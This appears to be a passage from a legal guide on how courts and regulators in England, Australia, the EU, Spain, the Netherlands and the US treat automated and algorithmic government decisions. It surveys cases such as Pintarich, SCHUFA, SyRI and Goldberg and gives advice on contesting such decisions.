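In England, Australia and other common-law countries, an official whom a statute gives a choice may not "fetter" her discretion by committing herself in advance to decide every case the same way. She also may not hand the choice to someone the statute doesn't authorise. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that an official who uncritically follows her department's own algorithm is probably fettering her discretion, and that one who uncritically follows a company's software may be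 improperly delegating it to the developer.

Two English cases from 1970 show roughly how far officials may rely on a policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, the government refused a company investment grants for its gas cylinders because its policy was to give none for items that cost less than £25 each. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed the policy because officials were still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, the housing minister refused to let a company dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. A judge overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

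Suppose a statute lets an official waive a debt, and she normally refuses if the person's fraud score is above 70. She may use 70 as a starting point, much as the government used £25. But she breaks the rule against fettering if a man who scores 82 sends her a hospital letter explaining his missed payments and she won't consider it because of his score. If a software company chose the threshold and she doesn't know what the score measures, she is also in much the same position as the housing minister.

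It is hard to prove that an official has broken either rule. Someone who has agreed with 500 scores in a row may have read all 500 files, so a claimant would need other evidence, such as a manager's email telling staff never to depart from the score. Zerilli and colleagues found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of the six countries they studied, though they expect more lawsuits. A claimant who wins often gets only a fresh decision, and the official can lawfully refuse him again as long as she has considered his letter.

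The rules also limit how an agency can design its system. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that agencies effectively bar staff from interfering with the results of software that is clearly better than people at a task. The bail study partly supports this advice. But an agency can't stop an official from using discretion that a statute gave her. The agency would have to ask the legislature to change the statute, or use the software only for parts of the decision that involve no discretion.

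### Whether an automated letter is a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether the tax office had made a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. After speaking to Pintarich, an officer typed some details into a template, and the system sent out a letter that the officer never read. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and it refused to waive most of the interest.

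All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich, because they held that to make a decision, an official must reach a conclusion in his own mind and then express it. This officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000, though he had authority to waive all of it. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear an appeal.

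The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. The officer had been doing his job with the necessary authority, and anyone reading the letter would have taken it for a decision. Kerr thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an agency could disown such a letter because of what its officer had been thinking. He also pointed out that agencies were already making decisions in bulk by computer, so a test that requires human thought was quickly becoming outdated. The majority had taken their test from an immigration case in which a tribunal member had clearly made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his decision became final.

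Under the majority's test, an agency might argue that people who receive fully automated debt notices have no decision to challenge, because no official reached a conclusion. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, examines this problem under Australia's main statute on judicial review and argues for a more flexible, modern reading of "decision". Claimants may have other ways to challenge a debt in court. Parliament can also pass laws that treat a computer's output as an agency's decision, as it already has for the registration of business names.

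Kerr's approach protects people who rely on official letters, and it wouldn't necessarily have bound the tax office to its mistake. The tax office could have argued that the error made the decision recorded in the letter legally invalid, but it chose not to. A better system might have prevented the dispute. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the officer could not change the letter's wording or its interest figure.

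### When producing a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions more directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a general ban that applies even if nobody complains. The ban does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

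SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's ability to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that dividing the work between two companies would otherwise leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't have the information. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that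 it was not obvious a score could be a decision, and that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. The ruling might therefore not cover a score that lenders treat as one factor among several.

The same reasoning could apply if a national agency scored benefit claims for fraud and sent the scores to the local councils that pay the benefits.

| What happens after a high score | Is there an automated decision? |
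|---|---|
| Software stops the payment until an official can check the claim | Very probably, because the claimant loses income before any official is involved |
| Council staff stop the payment in 98 of 100 cases without checking further | Probably, because the staff draw strongly on the score |
| Council staff ask for documents and keep paying in the meantime | Uncertain, because a review may not affect the claimant enough |

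The score may be lawful even if it counts as an automated decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something national law may authorise. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that law must at least let people get a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the decision. It also can't authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's other rules, such as the one requiring accurate data.

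An agency should check that its statute covers producing the score as well as using it. The German court had serious doubts about the national law on credit scores because that law covered only their use. A general duty to prevent fraud might be too vague to authorise scoring every claimant.

It is still unclear how often officials must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. It is also disputed whether the ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Court of Justice stressed that the SCHUFA case involved three parties, and an agency with its own model should be able to explain the score, so there is less of a gap in protection to close. But the claimant loses the same income either way. If officials stop payments almost automatically because of a score, the agency shouldn't escape Article 22 just because it runs the model itself.

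The test is how much a score influences the decision, so an accurate score that officials are right to follow could still count as an automated decision. To comply, the agency needs a law that authorises the score, and it has to give claimants the required safeguards. It doesn't have to make its officials disagree with the score more often.

### What the newer rules give the official

Newer rules in Britain, the EU, the United States and Australia are meant to make human involvement more than a formality, but they differ in how much power they give the official.

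| Rule | Does it apply in December 2026? | Can the official depart from the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes | Only if the agency or another law gives her the power |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act | Not until December 2027 at the earliest | She must be able to reject the model's output, but must still follow the statute on benefits |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | It requires human oversight but no specific power to override |
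| Australia's planned framework | No | Undecided |

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later replaced it with looser rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Agencies may make most decisions this way as long as they tell people about each decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and have a human intervene on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

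In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what makes human involvement meaningful. It says the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave the other decisions without any human involvement. If an official properly reads 15 of 120 files, the agency should treat the other 105 decisions as automated.

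The Act doesn't itself give officials the authority that the ICO describes. If an agency's staff can only click "approve", its decisions count as automated and it has to provide the safeguards. For most kinds of data, the agency may then carry on as before, which leaves an official who can see that a result is wrong still unable to change it.

A minister may also make regulations, with parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to accept very brief checks. The test for the intelligence services is already weaker. Their decisions don't count as entirely automated if a person has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, and an officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it has still had that opportunity.

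The ICO's draft also distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it takes. This makes sense for payment cards but could cause problems for benefits, where simple rules have done much of the harm. Software that averages a claimant's income is better seen as working out a fact about her, often wrongly, but an agency might argue that it is only applying a rule, and the draft's examples don't settle the point. The ICO is still consulting on the guidance and plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

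**The European Union.** The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

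Of the four sets of rules, these articles come closest to giving officials a real power to disagree, but that power covers the AI system's output, not the law on benefits. If the software miscalculates an allowance, an official could reject its figure, but she would still have to pay the amount set by the statute. The Act's preamble says that its definition of AI shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt.

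The two articles were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons for simplifying the rules. The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations now have to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

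Public authorities have longer to make existing systems comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but under the amended law that date applies only to systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin. An agency that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, unless it significantly changes the design. One that launches a month later could have to comply from the first day. This rewards agencies for launching early, even when it would be better to spend a few more months testing whether staff can catch the system's mistakes.

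In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, to US federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing, impact assessments, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

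An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following them would increase the overall risks or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. This may be sensible in an emergency, but the agency that wants to use the system also decides whether its reason for the waiver is good enough.

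Agencies largely judge their own compliance with the memorandum. They decide which of their systems are high-impact and whether they follow the memorandum's practices, then publish compliance plans and lists of their AI uses. An entry stating that a system has human oversight doesn't show that officials can disagree with the system. Claimants generally can't sue an agency for ignoring the memorandum, which is an instruction from one part of the executive to another. The memorandum also doesn't bind the states in their own decisions, so it wouldn't have stopped Michigan's automatic fraud findings.

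**Australia.** In response to the Robodebt inquiry, the government began consulting on a general legal framework for automated decisions in late 2024, but the framework is still at the planning stage. From 10 December 2026, agencies will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with the help of computer programs that use personal information. This may help people find out about a system, but it gives officials no new powers. For now, their powers depend on each programme's statute. Officials who cancel payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework have had legal discretion since 2022, while those who set levels of aged care have none.

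### Laws that stand in the way of an override

The most direct legal obstacle is a statute that prescribes a formula. An official applying Dana's income limit could at least correct the figure for May, because the legal test is what Dana actually earned. An official has much less discretion if the statute makes the software's output the test. Suppose a law entitles disabled people to "the hours of care that the assessment tool produces". If the tool gives too little weight to choking, a man who needs 30 hours and gets 20 has received all the care he is legally entitled to. If the law instead entitled him to the care he needs and treated the tool's result as evidence, an official could correct the mistake without a special power to override the tool.

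Duties to treat people equally can also make officials reluctant to depart from a recommendation. English public bodies must follow their published policies unless they have good reason not to. In Germany, the constitution guarantees equality before the law, so an agency that consistently handles cases in one way can become bound to treat similar cases the same way. An official who gives a woman three extra hours of care because she lives alone should expect others who live alone to ask for the same.

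This is a reason to record why she made the exception, but not to refuse it. The agency can also review the cases of others in the same position. Equal treatment may even require an override, because two people with the same score may differ in ways the score doesn't reflect. The agency should still check who benefits from overrides, since overrides that mostly help one ethnic group could themselves be unlawful discrimination.

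An official may agree that someone needs more help but have no authority under the budget rules to pay for it. In *R v Gloucestershire County Council, ex parte Barry* (1997), the House of Lords decided by three to two that a council could take its own resources into account when assessing a disabled man's needs. But once a council had accepted that providing a service was necessary, it could not refuse because it was short of money. An official should check that any spending limit applies to her before refusing on budget grounds, because the officer in *Pintarich* was wrong about his own limit.

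A contract that keeps a model secret from the officials who use it can prevent them from disagreeing with its scores. SCHUFA's trade secrets created this problem for lenders as well as borrowers. A welfare official who can't see how the model works is no better off than the Dutch tax officials who received unexplained scores. But if the statute gives her discretion, her agency's contract with the supplier doesn't excuse her from considering a claimant's new payslip. Before buying the model, the agency should insist on the right to test it and to show staff the main reasons for each score, because it will have much less bargaining power once its staff depend on the software.

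### Whether a binding formula is more accountable

One argument for making the formula binding is democratic. If a legislature debates a formula and puts it in a statute, everyone can read it, a claimant can work out what she should receive, and voters know whom to blame if it is unfair. The 500 officials who would otherwise use their discretion are unelected, and hardly anyone can see how they decide. One official might routinely give an extra £20 a week to people who remind him of his parents. A court that rejects an unlawful formula can correct the law for everyone, whereas a ruling on one official's judgement may help only the person who appealed.

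Legislatures often don't approve the formula itself. They may pass a law that lets a minister or an agency write it, and the agency may then leave important parts out of the published rules, as Australia did with the regression equations for aged care. Even a fully published formula may get little scrutiny, because few members of parliament can tell from a page of coefficients who will lose money. To judge a formula, legislators would need to see worked examples, test results and the number of people in each group who would receive less.

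Legislatures also cannot foresee every case. A statutory formula may work well for 99,000 people and badly for 1,000 with a rare disease, too few to have much influence at an election. Some of those 1,000 need help getting out of bed now, and amending the statute might take two years.

The case for a binding formula is strongest when the statute contains the whole formula and the formula depends on facts that people can check, such as age or earnings. It is much weaker when the formula estimates how much care someone needs or predicts whether they will commit fraud, especially if the agency can change it without a vote. For those decisions, the legislature could make the formula the normal rule but let officials depart from it in exceptional cases, much like the hardship clauses that Bovens and Zouridis proposed. The agency would report each year how often officials did so and why. If most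 of the exceptions were for people with the same disease, the legislature would know which part of the formula to change.

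## Contesting a decision made with a model

Someone who loses a benefit often has only a few weeks to appeal, and finding out how the agency reached its decision may take longer. An adviser should file the appeal first, even if it is only two sentences long, and then ask for the records. This matters most where payments continue only for people who appeal quickly.

### Finding out that a model was used

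Decision letters often don't mention software. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in late 2022. Texas refused them food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, although they qualified. Austin called repeatedly but never reached anyone who could explain why. Legal aid lawyers later traced the refusals to the state's automated eligibility system, which had wrongly refused thousands of other people. Austin could see only his own case, but lawyers with many clients can notice when several get the same unlikely result.

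The adviser should also write to the agency to ask whether any software produced a score, category, amount or draft text, what data it used, what it recommended and whether the official changed anything. An agency asked only whether AI made the decision can truthfully answer no if an official clicked "approve". In the EU and Britain, an agency normally has a month to answer a request for personal data. In the United States, people appealing about food stamps or Medicaid can examine their case file before the hearing.

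### Notice and a hearing in American law

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments. New York City let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but they could get a hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the city had to hold the hearing first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting.

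The city also had to tell recipients its reasons and let them speak, present evidence and question witnesses. The person deciding the case had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. That person had to base the ruling on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons.

Because of *Goldberg*, many American claimants can keep their payments during an appeal. If a state wants to cut someone's food stamps, she can usually keep them by asking for a hearing within the notice period, which may be only ten days. She may have to repay the money if she loses, so an adviser should warn her beforehand. The ruling concerned people already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants like Austin have the same constitutional protection.

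Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court ruled against George Eldridge, who wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits. It weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take the benefit away by mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- what those safeguards would cost the government, in money and in administrative work

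The Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than people on welfare because his benefits didn't depend on financial need. It also thought mistakes were less likely, since the decision rested mainly on doctors' reports and he could see his file and respond in writing. This reasoning could be harsh. A dissenting judge noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped.

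The same balance applies when software proposes the cut. Suppose a state pays injured workers $400 a month regardless of need, and its software proposes to stop 1,000 people's payments. Anyone cut off by mistake waits three months for a hearing. Staff could instead check each case before payments stop. Each check would cost $60 and delay the cut by two weeks, and the checks would catch three-quarters of the mistakes.

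| Share of proposed cuts that are wrong | Money that eligible people no longer have to wait for | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18,000 | $256,000 |
| 20% | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| 60% | $540,000 | $140,000 |

The state's cost includes two weeks of payments to people who don't qualify. A judge would consider more than the amounts in the columns, because an injured worker who loses $1,200 can also lose his flat. Still, the example shows how much depends on the error rate, which usually only the agency can measure. An adviser should ask for the agency's audits and the results of past appeals. If the agency has never checked its error rate, it will find it hard to argue that mistakes are rare.

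Even if software is at least as consistent as Eldridge's doctors, as the state might argue, the rule it applies can still be wrong. Automation also weakens the state's argument about cost, because a computer that calculates someone's benefit can print the figures it used at almost no expense.

Some protections come from statutes. According to The Contrarian, a 1988 law forbids cutting off anyone's benefits because of a computer match without first verifying the match and letting the person respond. The law covers matches that involve federal records, so it probably wouldn't help if a state compared only its own wage and benefit files. Colorado went further with a law that guaranteed notice, an explanation and human review of automated decisions in certain sectors, but it weakened that law in 2026, after the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit challenging the law.

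### The Houston teachers' secret scores

From about 2011, Houston's school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model compared pupils' test results with the results it had predicted, and attributed the difference to the teacher. The software company SAS owned the model and treated its code as a trade secret. The district didn't check the scores itself.

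The teachers' union and several of its members sued in 2014. Their expert was allowed to see some of the code under strict conditions, but could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it couldn't correct one teacher's score on its own. Each score depended on the others, so correcting one would mean rerunning the whole analysis, at considerable cost, and might change everyone's results.

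In 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. He reasoned that a teacher who couldn't check her score had no way to show that it was wrong, even if the cause was a simple typing error. He let SAS keep its code secret, but said that if this made a fair hearing impossible, the district would have to stop using the scores to fire teachers. He rejected the teachers' other main claims, including the argument that the model was too irrational to use.

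The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The ruling therefore doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is useful against any agency that says its supplier won't let it explain a result. The agency chose to buy a secret formula, so the person it harms shouldn't bear the consequences.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

A Dutch court took a similar approach to a whole system, SyRI, in February 2020. SyRI let government bodies combine records on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and much else, and used a secret risk model to flag people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not tell people the system had flagged them, so hardly anyone could have appealed individually.

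Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the law behind it. The government said fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law lacked other safeguards that might have made up for this.

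The secrecy around SyRI made it impossible to tell whether the system had discriminated or whether its flags were usually wrong. The court did not find either to be true, but it counted the uncertainty against the government instead of against the people SyRI had flagged. The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

### What explanation European law requires

The GDPR gives people subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

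The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result. The explanation has to be short and clear enough for her to challenge the decision, so a complicated formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not be sufficient. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough.

This kind of explanation would work well for Dana. If her letter said, "We refused your claim because you earned £3,800 in May; we would have paid if you had earned less than £2,000", she would immediately see the mistake. The explanation works less well when the rule is wrong, because a claimant might learn that she would have qualified with a lower income and not realise that the software had applied the wrong limit.

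A company can't avoid giving an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much to pass on. Austria had a law that generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. The process can be very slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed the woman a better explanation, and more than five years later the case went back to Vienna to settle what that explanation should be.

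The right to this explanation applies to automated decisions, so an agency may refuse by saying that an official made the decision. The adviser can answer with the SCHUFA ruling if officials nearly always follow the score. Either way, the person can still ask for the data the agency holds on her, which may be enough to find an error like Dana's. But the GDPR doesn't require an agency to keep paying her while she contests the decision.

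### Access to the source code in Spain

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that determines who gets a discount on their electricity bill because of low income or other difficulties. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) describes how it works in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against government records and shows a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. When BOSCO finds that someone doesn't qualify, it gives no reason.

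Civio, a non-profit that monitors public bodies, found that the program was refusing some widows who were entitled to the discount. It asked for the source code in 2018. The government offered technical descriptions and test results but withheld the code. It argued that publishing the code would infringe its copyright and help hackers, who might steal data on disability or domestic violence. It also argued that hackers might use its computers to mine cryptocurrency, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). Two courts sided with the government.

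The Tribunal Supremo overturned those rulings in September 2025. It accepted that the government owned the copyright, but reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward people for creative work and investment, while the state made this program to carry out a public duty. Making Civio promise not to share the code could limit the risk of misuse. The court found the security argument too general, because it would apply to any program and so prevent anyone from ever seeing public source code. Publishing code can also improve security, since outsiders may find weaknesses that the government has missed.

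The court decided that a description of BOSCO wasn't enough, because only the code could show whether the program followed the law. The description sets out what the designers meant the program to do, but the fault that harmed the widows might have been in how someone programmed it. The ruling doesn't open every government program, because judges still have to weigh the interests in each case. The code of a large neural network would also reveal much less than the code of an eligibility check, so an expert would need the trained model as well, and a way to test it on invented applicants.

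Civio won, but its management report for 2025 says it still didn't have the code at the end of that year. The ruling also didn't change BOSCO or give anyone the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) says only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. It attributes this to the complicated process and the lack of reasons for refusals as well as the software, so the figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

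### Reaching a reviewer who can decide differently

A new reviewer may be impartial in the sense required by *Goldberg* and still have to use the same formula. The adviser can check by asking the reviewer, "If everything my client says is true, could you reach a different result?" If the answer is yes, the adviser should concentrate on evidence, preferably something the software never received, such as a payslip or a letter from a doctor who has examined the client. It also helps to ask the reviewer to read that evidence before looking at the score.

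If the reviewer cannot depart from the formula, as in Australian aged care, more evidence about the client may not help. The adviser then has to argue that the formula is unlawful, which usually means going to court. The internal appeal may still be worth finishing, because courts often refuse to hear a case until the person has used the other routes, and the reviewer's written refusal to depart from the formula may be the best evidence that nobody could.

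Reviewers with the power to disagree also need the agency's support. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to design these jobs so that staff have the time and backing to overturn a result. Claimants can't see whether a reviewer has that time or backing, but an adviser who handles many appeals can at least record how often each office changes a decision and whether the reasons it gives mention the client's evidence.

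### What appeal figures can and can't show

Insurers running private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for treatment in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

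| What happened to every 1,000 refusals | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 |
| The insurer reversed the refusal on appeal | 93 |
| The insurer upheld the refusal on appeal | 22 |

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that 80% of all refusals were mistakes. The true share could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the other 885 refusals would have been reversed, to about 98%, if all of them would have been. KFF adds that some requests may have succeeded on appeal only because the doctor supplied a missing document. In those cases the patient did need the treatment, but the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence available. The figures also don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

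Appeal results vary widely between insurers. Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals its patients appealed. In traditional Medicare, where the rules and treatments differ, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022.

Checking a random sample of refusals avoids relying only on the cases people choose to appeal. The health department's inspector general checked a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but at the same rate, the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 would include more than 500,000 wrong ones.

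Successful appeals do not show that the system corrects itself. Insurers reversed only 93 of every 1,000 refusals, and those patients still had to wait. More than 80% of appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024. If insurers were learning from their mistakes, that share would probably have fallen, unless most reversals were due to missing documents. Insurers also have little financial reason to learn, because they avoid paying for the care refused in the other 907 cases.

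The Court in *Mathews* considered two reversal rates. Claimants had won 58.6% of appeals at one stage, but the government pointed out that it had reversed only 3.3% of its decisions overall. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

### Which remedies have stopped a faulty system

An individual appeal is usually the quickest way to restore one person's payment, but it rarely changes the software. Robodebt, for example, kept running despite many tribunal defeats. Most of the systems below stopped or changed after someone challenged the method itself in court.

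| System | What stopped or changed it | Approximate time in use by then |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | The agency ended them in the year that claimants sued | 2 years |
| Arkansas's care formula | A lawsuit by people who had lost hours of care | 2 years |
| Robodebt's online averaging | One claimant's case in the Federal Court | 3 years |
| Idaho's care budgets | A class action | 5 years |
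| Poland's profiling of unemployed people | A constitutional case, followed by a change in the law | 5 years |
| Houston's teacher scores | A lawsuit by a union and some of its members | 6 years |
| SyRI | A lawsuit by campaign groups and a union | 6 years |

The list leaves out faulty systems that nobody has discovered, so the typical delay is probably longer than it suggests. In some cases the lawsuits may also get too much credit, because Michigan was under political pressure too and Houston had stopped renewing its contract for the scores before it settled.

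In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. This works well for automated decisions, because the software has applied the same rule to the whole group and the court can decide once whether that rule is lawful. But class actions are slow, particularly when claimants seek money. Michigan's claimants waited more than eight years for their settlement.

Complaining to an ombudsman is free, and the ombudsman can examine an agency's records without waiting for a trial. Australia's ombudsman reported on Robodebt within a year of its online system's launch, and on the aged care algorithm within a year of its introduction. But he could only make recommendations. The government improved its Robodebt letters but kept averaging people's incomes, and it only "noted" his call for an override in aged care. Poland's human rights commissioner was able to take the profiling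 rules to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that the government should have put the rules in a statute, and profiling ended the following year.

Auditors can find people who never complained, because they can sample from all cases. They are less useful in an emergency, since they choose their own subjects and often report after the damage is done. The National Audit Office published its account of HMRC's child benefit checks in 2026, months after HMRC had restored the payroll check. HMRC restored it about two months after the full rollout, the fastest correction described here, following news reports about families who had wrongly lost their payments. Journalists can't order an agency to do anything, but a minister may act within days to end bad publicity.

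An adviser can use several of these routes at once, by appealing for the client, sending the ombudsman a group of similar cases and looking for an organisation willing to sue. The agency may try to end a test case by giving the client what she wants. In 2019 Australia's government cancelled the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who had challenged Robodebt in court, which avoided a ruling on averaging until Deanna Amato's case later that year. Ending a class action or a campaign group's case this way is much harder, because the agency would have to settle with everyone or stop using the method.
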